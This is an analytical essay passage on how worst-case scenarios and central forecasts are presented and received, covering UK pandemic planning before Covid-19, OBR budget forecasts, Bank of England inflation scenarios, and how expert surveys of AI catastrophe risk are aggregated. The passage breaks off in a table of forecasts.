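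Even the plan for a small outbreak may not have existed. From 2008 to 2019 the assessments repeatedly said that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it and received only interim plans belonging to two health agencies, one marked as an internal document.

The influenza scenario was much more prominent. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first-day briefing called pandemic flu the government's highest risk. It put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. Multiplying these numbers gives an expected 22,500 deaths a year, which is far too high because the 3% covers pandemics of any severity. None of the three twentieth-century pandemics killed anything like 750,000 people in Britain.

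Still, the briefing presented a severe outcome to the right minister on his first day, yet the country had no plan to stop such a disease from spreading. John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases, attributed the lack of a plan to the scenario, which described a largely unmitigated outbreak. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He told the inquiry that he had begun to sound like a "broken record", having repeated the point to the Cabinet Office twice in 2014.

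### One scenario or several

In July 2009, early in the swine flu pandemic, officials published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths in the UK. The final official count was 457. This was the background to Hine's worry that people would read such scenarios as predictions. Another danger was that ministers would learn to ignore the next worst-case scenario.

The Royal Academy of Engineering, which carried out the first external review of the national assessment in 2021, advised officials to write a range of scenarios for each risk. Several scientists told the inquiry that they agreed. Hammond objected partly on staffing grounds, but she also argued that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. She said officials used the assessment to identify general capabilities that they could adapt quickly to whatever happened.

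That isn't a good defence of a single scenario, because the capabilities carried over badly. The influenza plan relied on antiviral drugs and a vaccine, and there were none for the new virus. Hammond was right that planners can't write dozens of scenarios for every risk. But writing one more, for a new disease that contact tracing failed to contain, would probably have taken very little effort compared with the harm caused by not having it.

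The academy also advised against prioritising risks mainly by likelihood, because likelihood is hard to assess, and Hallett agrees. The advice is sensible for deciding what to build over ten years, but much less useful once an outbreak has begun and a minister has to decide within days how much disruption to accept.

### From 28 January to 28 February

On 28 January 2020 the prime minister's health adviser asked Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, what the plans were under different scenarios. Whitty (2020), in *Contingency plans for virus*, replied that only two were probably worth planning for, and gave no probability for either. In the first, which he called the current situation, China controlled its outbreak and Britain had a few imported cases. In the second, the reasonable worst case, each patient would infect two or three others, perhaps 2% of patients would die,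 cases would double every three to five days, and a significant pandemic could develop within weeks.

He did explain that overreacting could be expensive, since by one World Bank estimate SARS had cost the global economy $40 billion, and that underreacting would be worse. He also expected it to take a few weeks to learn whether China had succeeded. At his doubling times, an outbreak grows 18- to 128-fold in three weeks, so waiting for the evidence could use up much of the time available to act on it.

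The next day Whitty described the same two scenarios to COBR, the government's emergency committee, and called the second one plausible, though it might take weeks to months to unfold. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, was not at the meeting. On 30 January he received a briefing note that Keith described as apparently concerned only with repatriation, mainly a flight to bring British citizens home from Wuhan. The note omitted the worst case the committee had heard, but it did so in favour of the day's news rather than a central estimate.

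On 31 January the Cabinet heard that each patient infected two and a half to three others and that 2% died. At that death rate, about 670,000 people would have died if half the population had caught the disease. The passages of the minutes discussed at the hearing contain no such calculation, and ministers went on to discuss developing countries and evacuations. Johnson recalled Hancock telling them that there would be no problem if China "gripped" the outbreak and that it could be very serious if it did not.

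The BBC (2023) reported that Whitty told the inquiry he had mentioned possible deaths of "maybe 100,000 to 300,000" at a meeting with Johnson on 4 February. Johnson's private secretary and the health department's top official recorded or remembered Johnson being sceptical. He had pointed out that people had also predicted very high deaths from swine flu and BSE, or mad cow disease. Johnson said he did not remember this.

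By 24 February the private secretary, Imran Shafi, was writing that the subject had been "fairly abstract" for Johnson and that he wanted to start showing Johnson the decisions he might face. Two days later Hancock told COBR that the worst-case planning assumptions looked close to becoming the ordinary ones. Johnson was again absent and told the inquiry that nobody had passed this on to him.

The paper that finally alarmed Johnson came from Hammond's secretariat on 28 February. In its reasonable worst case, about half the population would fall ill and up to 520,000 people could die. The paper described a global pandemic as increasingly likely but not yet certain, and it advised using the numbers for planning because "they are not a prediction". According to Johnson, it also said the disease might resemble a bad flu pandemic or something milder. He remembered asking his officials which it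 was, because he did not know what to expect.

The question was reasonable, because the standard warning against treating a worst case as a prediction left him with no idea whether its chance was 1% or 50%. Even at 10%, a worst case of 520,000 deaths would mean 52,000 expected deaths, more than six times the 8,000 or so that Whitty said flu kills in an average year. According to Shafi's notes of the meeting that day, Johnson asked about the strategy and when the big decisions would come, then remarked that overreaction does the biggest damage. But Johnson also asked for a major increase in preparations across government.

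Hallett's *Module 2 Report* calls February 2020 "a lost month". She found that all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population would be infected in the reasonable worst case, with a very significant loss of life, and still failed to take the necessary steps. How much individuals within those governments knew varied widely. Counsel referred to a worst case of about 800,000 deaths that was already circulating in January, but Johnson said he had never seen that number.

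### Why the worst case was not convincing

Johnson said ministers could see the numbers but "didn't think that the RWCS [reasonable worst-case scenario] was very likely to happen". He blamed past experience with SARS, MERS and swine flu, which had all sounded frightening but had done little harm in Britain. He called the conclusion people drew from this "fallacious inductive logic".

The method used earlier for clean test records shows the fallacy. Counting BSE, Britain had been through four alarms without a catastrophe. If each alarm had the same chance of becoming a catastrophe, that record would still be compatible with a chance of up to 53%. The earlier alarms also had little in common with the new virus. Keith pointed out that neither BSE nor swine flu had a 2% fatality rate.

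This fits the research on learning from experience better than it fits anchoring. Johnson had no low official death toll to anchor on, but he remembered several warnings that had come to nothing. He said he changed his mind partly because of the news from northern Italy, where the authorities had locked down 11 towns by 21 February. Those scenes had "really rattled" him, he said, though the estimate of 100,000 to 300,000 deaths three weeks earlier apparently had not.

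In February 2020, therefore, people clearly neglected a tail scenario, but this was only partly a case of crowding out, because nobody had published a central estimate of deaths that could displace the worst case. The baseline was the first of Whitty's two scenarios, in which China regained control. Calling it the current situation may have made it seem natural to expect.

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 21 November 2023* (2023), Whitty describes the chance of a pandemic as very small at the start of January and rising continually until the end of February. Ministers needed to hear about that rise, though Whitty might object that any probability would soon have been out of date. Weekly estimates of, say, 5%, then 15%, then 40% would have been rough and perhaps wrong, but they would have made it harder to treat the worst case as just as remote in late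 February as it had been in January.

### The same number in March

On 16 March a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published an estimate that an unmitigated epidemic would infect roughly 81% of Great Britain's population and kill about 510,000 people. The government already had almost the same figures. This time the death estimate became famous, and within a week the country was in lockdown.

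One difference was that Ferguson's team also modelled what might happen if the government acted. Slowing the epidemic without trying to suppress it would still have led to around 250,000 deaths and overwhelmed intensive care. A severe outcome was now the likely result of the plan itself, no longer a remote alternative to it.

However, the model probably gets too much credit for the change. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than earlier estimated and that the existing approach could overwhelm hospitals. The government announced its first broad restrictions on the day the Imperial paper came out. The worst case did persuade people, but by then the evidence was making it the expected case.

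Seven months later, another worst case caused the opposite problem. On 31 October, Johnson announced a second lockdown for England, and his scientific advisers presented charts to explain why. The highest curve on one chart reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December, roughly four times the first wave's peak. Modellers had produced that curve weeks earlier, assuming no new restrictions, and newer runs already gave lower numbers. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told MPs a few days later that the chart came from work on a new reasonable worst case, and that he regretted it if this had not been clear. The UK Statistics Authority criticised the government for not publishing the information behind its data promptly enough.

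Deaths never approached 4,000 a day, but that does not show the scenario was wrong, because it assumed there would be no lockdown. The advisers' mistake was to show an old, extreme curve to millions of people who had no way of knowing what it was. The lockdown that this misleading chart supported is easier to defend, though it came late. The inquiry concluded that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made the November one shorter or even unnecessary.

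### What hindsight does to the evidence

The witnesses at the inquiry knew how the pandemic had turned out, and some had reputations to protect. Johnson's claim that all of Whitehall shared his mindset spreads the blame. His account of his own disbelief is more credible, because it matches notes from February 2020 and reflects badly on him.

The inquiry cannot show whether a different document would have led to a different decision, because none of the four UK governments had received a probability or a wider set of scenarios. In February 2020 all four knew about the same worst case and reacted too slowly. Comparing them is useful for some other questions. In autumn 2020, for instance, Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown.

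The choice of which events to investigate is also biased, because a worst case that officials considered, sensibly set aside and never saw happen is unlikely to get an inquiry. Hine reviewed a pandemic much milder than the worst case and worried that people would take worst cases too literally. Hallett investigated a catastrophe and found that governments had not taken their worst cases seriously enough. Both may be right, but each inquiry draws attention to the error that had just been made.

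In the inquiry's best-known estimate, Hallett says that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or approximately 23,000. The estimate came from Ferguson's team, and her published statement gives no range around it. The GB News article *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's objection that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact.

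They are right that the estimate came from a model, and it should have included a range. The direction of the effect is much less doubtful. When cases are doubling every few days, restrictions that work at all will prevent more infections if they start a week sooner. How many deaths this would have prevented depends on how people would have behaved in a week when the danger was less visible, which no inquiry can observe.

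### What the government has changed

The classified assessment of 2022 contains more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases, which removes the most obvious gap. Hallett welcomed this in 2024 but called the improvements a work in progress, and said the government had not clearly explained how it would carry out the academy's advice more fully. The 2022 assessment also did not appear to cover how one emergency sets off another. In April 2022, a government board found that there was still no full risk assessment of measures such as lockdown, which partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

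In November 2025 Hallett listed multiple-scenario planning among the main lessons of her second report. Her 19 formal recommendations covered other matters, including the scientific advisory group, emergency powers and communication with the public. The UK government (2026) concentrated on those 19 in its response, published on 25 March 2026, and officials have passed the other findings to policy teams.

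The single worst case also remains central to the national system, which now has to cover emergencies that AI could make worse. The 2026 register puts the likelihood of a catastrophic pandemic at 5% to 25% over five years, and a planner can use that range to decide how much protective equipment to store. Johnson could not have used it to answer his question on 28 February 2020, which was about a virus that had already reached Britain.

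## Published risks in budget and central bank forecasts

British budget forecasts contain the probabilities that Boris Johnson's pandemic briefings lacked. Under the government's main fiscal rule, revenue must cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent public body, makes the official forecasts and judges whether the government is on course to meet the rule. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October budget, gives a median forecast of a £15 billion surplus in 2029–30, known in British politics as "headroom".

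The same document has the figures that a reader would need to judge whether £15 billion is a lot.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Margin in the central forecast | £15 billion |
| Average revision to the third-year borrowing forecast since the pandemic | £18 billion |
| Median gap between forecast and outcome three years ahead, since 2010 | £34 billion |
| Chance of meeting the rule | 56% |
| Chance of missing it | 44% |
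| Deficit with a one-in-five chance of being exceeded | about £70 billion |

According to the OBR, a 60% chance of meeting the rule would require a margin of about £25 billion, and a 70% chance about £50 billion. Each extra £1 billion therefore adds roughly 0.4 percentage points to the chance, and the £15 billion margin raises it from 50% to only 56%.

The 56% also doesn't show how large a shortfall might be. Suppose that forecast errors follow a bell curve with a median size of £34 billion, as the record since 2010 might suggest. The chance of meeting the rule would then be about 61%, close to the official figure, but the chance of a deficit above £70 billion would be about 5% instead of 20%. The OBR's simulations have a much wider spread than that bell curve, but this barely changes the chance of meeting the rule. Even the fan chart omits the worst cases, because its shading covers only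 the middle 80% of outcomes.

### Which figures people used

The OBR's three senior members write in their foreword that they consider the analysis of uncertainty "as important as the central forecast". But the OBR's one-paragraph online summary, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (2026), gives no probability. It describes the margin as "small relative to risks around the forecast", which is correct but could apply to either a 56% or a 75% chance.

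The trade press led with the margin. A typical headline was Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026), and the article attributed a fall of more than £8 billion to the conflict. The OBR puts the fall since the previous November at £7 billion, about a fifth of its median error. Over the same period, the chance of meeting the rule fell from 59% to 56%.

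Not all of the coverage crowded out the risks. Alencar (2026), in the City AM article *Healey faces ‘£11bn hole’ as growth slashed and inflation to rise*, led with a number from the OBR's discussion of risks. The £11 billion is the extra spending needed in 2031–32 to stop day-to-day budgets from shrinking in real terms at departments with no promise of protection from cuts. The article said that the chancellor, John Healey, "will have to find" the money. He could instead let the cuts happen, so the headline presented a pressure on his plans as a shortfall.

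Some readers look first at the risks. In *The icebergs ahead* (2026), the political commentator Sam Freedman calls the OBR forecast by far the most interesting thing about a budget, because it highlights the problems a government is storing up. His paying subscribers follow policy closely and are probably not typical readers. A House of Lords committee recently urged the OBR to keep trying to raise interest in its annual report on fiscal risks, which suggests the report has fewer readers than the committee would like.

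Ministers have less choice about which number to use, because Parliament requires the OBR to judge the rule on a central forecast. A government passes with a £1 billion margin and fails with a £1 billion shortfall, although its chance of meeting the rule differs by less than one percentage point between the two. Healey's margin is about half the average that chancellors have kept since 2010. He may have neglected the 44% chance of missing the rule, or decided it was better than raising taxes. Freedman's account, in which the government wanted a budget with little drama and no unpopular tax rises, fits the second explanation better.

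### Risks that come from the government itself

The probability of meeting the rule holds only if the government carries out its stated plans. For example, the forecast includes a rise in fuel duty in July 2027. If the duty stayed frozen instead, the margin would fall to about £10 billion, and the chance of meeting the rule to about 54%.

Larger plans have slipped too. In October 2024 the OBR forecast that the current budget would reach surplus in 2027–28. A year later the date had moved to 2028–29, and it has since moved to 2029–30. Tom Josephs, one of the OBR's three senior members, told City AM that there had been a "bit of a pattern" of governments borrowing more in the near term and delaying tax rises or spending restraint. Shocks and weak growth explain some of the delays, but a probability based on stated policy cannot account for governments' tendency to change that policy.

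The same limitation mattered far more in the United States. In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion over the next ten years and published a fan chart with the projection. Congress passed a large tax cut that May. Over the ten years the government ran deficits totalling about $6.1 trillion. Most of the difference came from later legislation, which the fan chart excluded because it showed only the uncertainty under existing policy. Even a member of Congress who had studied the chart carefully would have had a poor idea of how likely a deficit was.

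### A severe scenario that looks mild

The OBR also published a "severe shock" scenario for energy prices in October. Oil peaks at around $115 a barrel in 2027, inflation reaches about 6%, and the economy grows by less than half a percent that year. Borrowing is up to £17 billion higher than in the central forecast in 2027–28, and £6 billion higher by 2031–32. The £17 billion difference is half the OBR's median forecast error three years ahead.

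One reason is that inflation helps the Treasury in this scenario. Wages rise with prices, and because the government has frozen income tax thresholds, more of people's pay is taxed at higher rates. By 2031–32 this reduces borrowing by £13 billion. In the same year, departments would need £13 billion more to buy what they could have bought in the central forecast. That loss does not count as borrowing unless the government makes it up, so the borrowing figures leave out much of the damage.

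The scenario is also less extreme than its name suggests. The OBR set its energy prices one standard deviation above the path implied by futures markets, and on a bell curve about one outcome in six is higher than that. The central forecast used energy prices from August. By the time the OBR finished the report in October, oil and gas futures were close to their highest since the conflict began, so the central forecast was probably no longer in the middle of the range of likely outcomes.

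The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), published in July, considers more extreme outcomes. Its baseline assumes 50 years of stable growth without a major shock. An alternative scenario assumes a shock every nine years, as in recent decades, which adds around 50% of GDP to the national debt by 2075–76. The scenario with regular shocks is therefore closer to Britain's experience than the baseline is. The OBR says that none of these paths is a forecast, since a government would almost certainly act before debt rose that far.

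### What the fiscal reports model for AI

In its October forecast, the OBR expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, but calls the scale and timing of this effect highly uncertain.

The July report has a box on a scenario in which AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. National income is the same as in the baseline, but tax revenue is nearly 4% of GDP lower. The average tax rate over the projection is 46% on wages and 27% on profits, so the government loses 19p for every pound that moves from wages to profits. Losing nearly 4% of GDP therefore implies that about a fifth of national income has moved. In an economy of the size forecast for 2029–30, the lost revenue would be around £140 billion, more than nine times Healey's margin.

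The OBR describes the scenario as highly stylised and places the fall in labour's share at the high end of the published research, though one recent study includes a larger fall. It does not say how likely the scenario is. It then lists other risks without modelling them in the box: gains from AI that end up offshore, higher unemployment, the cost of retraining workers, and foreign AI industries that draw capital away from Britain and push up interest rates. These are all economic risks and do not include an AI-assisted cyber attack or pandemic, either of which could cost the Treasury a great deal.

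The central forecast therefore includes a modest benefit from AI, while the large loss appears in a box in a different document. The OBR's choice is defensible because the loss would build up over decades and the October forecast covers five years. But a chancellor who reads only the budget forecast will see AI mostly as a source of growth.

### A tail with a probability and a loss

Unlike the AI box, the Lehman Brothers table of August 2005 gave both a probability and a loss for every scenario. Gerardi and colleagues reprinted it in a 2008 paper on the subprime crisis.

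| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Unnamed | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The expected loss was 6.0%, only slightly above the base case, and the meltdown contributed just a seventh of it. The base case was a good summary for someone who owned the whole pool.

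But banks cut such pools into slices, which behaved very differently. A slice that absorbed the pool's losses between 8% and 12% would lose nothing in the first three scenarios, about 78% of the investment in the pessimistic one, and all of it in the meltdown. Its most likely loss is zero, but its expected loss is about 17%. An investor in this slice who relied on the base case would have missed the risk entirely, although the table contained everything needed to calculate it.

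A safer slice, which loses money only after the pool has lost 20%, survives all five scenarios, including the meltdown. House prices fall by about 14% in total in the meltdown scenario, but they fell by more than a fifth nationally in the real crash. Investors could have read the whole table, believed every number and still concluded that the top slices were safe. The table is at best a partial example of crowding out, because it did include a severe scenario and its probability. The scenario wasn't severe enough, and the 5% probability it was given now looks too low as well.

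### The Bank of England drops its central forecast

In 2026 the Bank of England replaced its central forecast with scenarios and then went back to a central forecast. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on removing a central estimate, but the effect is hard to isolate because the Bank made the change during an energy crisis that would have altered people's expectations anyway.

The change had begun with a review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve (*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, 2024). After some 60 interviews and a comparison with six other central banks, he reported that the Bank of England's forecasts had become much less accurate in recent years, but that other forecasters' accuracy had declined to a similar degree. He was more critical of how the Bank used its forecast. It relied on the forecast more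 than its peers did to explain decisions, even though the forecast did not always represent what the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, expected.

The Bank of England's central forecast assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets, whether or not the Monetary Policy Committee agreed with that path. Ben Bernanke advised the Bank to put less emphasis on the central forecast and to publish alternative scenarios alongside it rather than in its place. He also wanted to drop the fan charts, which he thought attracted little public attention.

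The Bank of England published its *Monetary Policy Report* on 30 April 2026, after war in the Middle East had driven up energy prices. The report had three scenarios, all of which assumed the interest rates implied by markets. "Second-round effects" are further rises in wages and prices as workers and companies respond to the initial increases.

| Scenario | Energy prices | Second-round effects | Peak inflation | Inflation after three years |
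|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow futures markets | None | A little over 3½% | A little below 2% |
| B | Similar peak, but stay higher | Modest | A little over 3½% | Close to 2% |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Much stronger | Over 6% | Around 2½% |

The committee voted 8–1 to keep its interest rate at 3.75%, with one member voting to raise it. The only other recent time the Bank left out its central forecast was in May 2020, early in the pandemic, when it published a single "illustrative scenario" that was effectively its best guess.

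### Did the middle scenario become the baseline?

Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, has warned that an odd number of scenarios can be unfortunate because people tend to assume that the middle one is central. Alan Taylor, a current member, repeated the warning that June in his speech *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). Scenario B was an obvious candidate to be mistaken for the central one because it was in the middle of the list, its assumptions were moderate, and its inflation path ended close to the Bank's 2% target, as the old central forecasts usually did.

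Taylor worked out what the old method would have produced and called it Scenario T, for "traditional". It combined A's energy prices with B's modest second-round effects, and it lay between the two. A reader who took B as the central forecast would therefore have been too pessimistic about inflation, but only slightly, since A and B were nearly the same for the first year.

In its regular survey of people who work in financial markets, the Bank asked where they expected interest rates to be at the end of 2026 under scenarios A, B and C. Their answers differed between the scenarios, and Taylor considered them in line with how the committee would probably react. The respondents could therefore distinguish the scenarios when a questionnaire named each one, but the survey does not show which scenario they had in mind when they traded, or whether they gave C any weight.

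The survey also still asked respondents for the "most likely" path of interest rates, and they gave one. The Bank of England's own report still included a single inflation forecast for the next six months. The Bank described that forecast as consistent with both A and B, and said inflation would be higher under C. Readers therefore had good reason to treat C as the exception, even without a central forecast for the full three years.

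None of this settles whether B became the baseline. A good test would have given some readers the three scenarios and others the same three plus T, then asked both groups what they expected to happen. By mid-June the question mattered less, because falling energy prices had brought an updated B close to an updated A.

There is better evidence about the tail scenario. Taylor thought that rates "can and should" resume falling if something like Scenario T came about, and he considered Scenario C an extreme case. Yet he favoured holding rates until the outlook was clearer, partly because of what he called a substantial opposing tail risk. So at least one voting member had a central case in mind but waited partly because of the tail. Waiting had few drawbacks, however, because the committee could change its mind at the next meeting, an option that a government deciding whether to build vaccine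 factories does not have.

### The case for keeping a central forecast

Taylor's speech mainly defended the central forecast. His best argument was that every scenario is a departure from some baseline, so forecasters need to know what that baseline is. If the baseline is wrong, the scenarios will usually contain the same error.

His recent example was the Bank's use of the market path for interest rates in its forecasts. Investors in long-term interest-rate contracts want extra compensation for risk, which can push that path above the rates people expect. By using it, the Bank had been assuming tighter policy than was likely, which should have pulled its inflation forecast below 2%. To bring inflation back to target, the forecasts in effect had to assume additional spending by households and companies. That spending didn't happen, and the Bank repeatedly revised its inflation forecast down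 from February 2025 to February 2026. A severe scenario built on those forecasts would have started from an inaccurate baseline.

This episode also supports the argument from accountability. Economists could see that the Bank's errors ran in one direction because they had one published path each quarter to compare with what happened. With scenarios A, B and C, almost any inflation rate between 3½% and 6% would have been close to something the Bank had published. Similarly, the OBR can say how much of the change in the margin against the British fiscal rule came from interest rates and how much from policy because it compares one central forecast with the next.

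Taylor also argued that households and companies need a sense of the most likely path, and that markets and commentators will provide one if the Bank does not. His own speech supports the second claim, since it supplied the missing forecast within eight weeks.

The need to set a single interest rate is a weaker argument for a central forecast than it seems. The Bank of England tested simple rules for setting rates in each scenario, but noted that these rules assume everyone knows which scenario will happen. The committee did not know, so it had to balance the risk of doing too little against the risk of doing too much. To do that, it needed some idea of how likely each scenario was, which a central path would not have provided. Taylor seems to agree, since he would like the Bank to publish rough probabilities with its scenarios.

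He defended fan charts on similar grounds: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." A single line without bands may suggest precision that the forecaster doesn't have, as McMahon and colleagues also found in their chart experiments. Taylor thinks the Bank's fan charts got a bad reputation because the central forecasts inside them were sometimes wrong, and because the Bank had no separate tool for discussing extreme events. On this view, the fan chart and Scenario C serve different purposes, and the Bank would have done better to publish both.

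The Bank returned to a central projection in its July report, as the OBR mentions in a note comparing its own assumptions with the Bank's. Energy markets had also shifted by October. In April, the Bank's staff had used energy option prices to place scenario C, in which inflation peaked at around 6%, at roughly the 95th percentile, leaving about a one-in-twenty chance of a worse outcome. Six months later, the OBR's severe shock had a similar inflation peak, but markets gave roughly a one-in-six chance that energy prices would exceed those it assumed.

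The two scenarios differ in that C's peak comes partly from much stronger second-round effects, while the OBR gets to 6% from energy prices alone. Still, 6% inflation seems to have become considerably more likely between April and October. A reader who saw only the descriptions "adverse" and "severe" would not have known this.

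## What summary figures leave out in AI surveys, forecasts and trials

The Bank of England could get a rough probability for an extreme oil price from traded oil options. AI catastrophes have no comparable market, so anyone who wants a probability usually asks a group of experts and combines their answers, and the method of combining them can remove the tail.

Suppose eight experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and two put it at 40%. The median is 1%, the same as if all ten had said 1%. The mean is 8.8%, and the two higher estimates account for 8 of those 8.8 points. If the catastrophe would cost £10 billion, the expected loss is £100 million using the median and £880 million using the mean.

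The argument for the mean is that nobody knows which expert is right, and if all ten are equally likely to be, the chance of catastrophe is the average of their answers. The argument for the median is that one careless or strategic answer can't change it much. If one of the two worried experts had said 90%, the mean would have risen to 13.8% and the median would still be 1%. The median would also stay at 1% if four of the ten said 40%, which would hide a serious disagreement. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 2.3% for the original answers.

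All of these methods are defensible, so when a report gives only one result, readers can't see the choice behind it. "Eight said 1% and two said 40%" is short enough to print in full, and it shows a disagreement to look into. The two may know something the others don't, or they may have misread the question.

### Older estimates of extinction risk

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using several versions of a question about human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for a version that also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

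A reader who saw only the 5% figure might not realize how many researchers were much more worried. On a related question that assumed AI would one day outperform humans at every task, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Who is surveyed can matter more than which average is reported. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question as the researchers. The audience's mean was 50.5% and its median was between 40% and 60%, so the two averages were close to each other and far above any average from the researchers. People who attend such an event are probably more worried about AI risk than most.

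Sometimes no average is informative. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who worked together because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%. The midpoint, about 10%, is half the concerned group's estimate and more than 80 times the sceptical group's.

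### One chance in five

The best-known recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025.

The experts considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new AI-specific precautions, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

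Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The table shows the five with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
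| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

These probabilities are means. The intervals show how precisely the survey measured each mean, not the range of expert opinion, and they would narrow with more participants even if the experts still disagreed as much. About 120 participants claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If most of them rated that risk, an interval of this width implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below zero, a spread that wide around a mean of 21.5% probably means that many experts gave low figures and some gave very high ones. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophe was.

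The medians would therefore probably be lower, and fewer than 18 risks might pass 10%. A mean is the better choice for estimating an expected loss, but these means aren't directly comparable with the 5% median from 2023.

The format may also have pushed the numbers up. An expert with no idea at all could put 20 points on each of the five levels, and 20 is close to the highest mean in the table. The panel clearly didn't just split its points evenly, since that would give an average severity of 3.0 out of 5 and the top risks scored about 3.5. But people may still be inclined to put some points on every level when they are given five to fill in.

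### What counts as a catastrophe

A risk could count as catastrophic in any of ten ways, including more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, a global collapse of democracy or a global loss of privacy. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each life at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and that irreversible authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

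Some experts may not have had a disaster in mind. One wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. At that rate, the total would reach $100 billion, the financial threshold for catastrophe, in five years without any single terrible event. Another asked whether to count all the harm or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI.

University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), a press release from one of the institutions behind the study, kept the alternatives together, describing a chance of at least 10% of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance that AI would either become capable of dangerous weapons work or do "mass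 harm that could kill millions". The article gave the full definition further down, but a reader who stopped at the first sentence would have learned only about the deaths. The most extreme part of a broad definition displaced the rest, much as it did in the GB News headline on the British pandemic scenario.

### Who the experts were

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, directly or through people already taking part, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 participants came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of those who gave an affiliation, nearly half worked at universities and only nine worked at companies building the most advanced AI.

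Each person rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of specialists per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but people often choose a specialty because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their experts are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions.

A panel like this may be better at ranking risks than at estimating their probabilities, though even the ranking is uncertain among the highest-ranked risks, where the average severities of the five in the table range only from 3.44 to 3.49.

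### Can all the probabilities be right?

If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Probably few of the participants would have agreed that a catastrophe by 2030 was that likely.

But the risks are far from independent. AI that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and competition between developers could make either more likely. If every catastrophe counted under every heading, the chance of at least one would be only 21.5%, the highest probability given for any single risk. The published probabilities are therefore compatible with an overall chance anywhere from about one in five to near certainty. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall probability, because they did not ask for an overall estimate.

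One more question would have been enough to find out. Without it, the 24 figures might each be reasonable alone but implausible as a set, and a government could not add them up to decide how much to spend on AI risk as a whole.

A reader commenting on Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by one of the study's authors, wondered how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all causes and not only AI. If they would hardly change, experts might be blaming AI for dangers that exist anyway, because companies now use AI in almost everything.

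### Newer panels

A survey in May and June 2026 partly answers that question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their views on a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The figures below are the median expert's, under two assumptions about how fast AI improves up to 2030.

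| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
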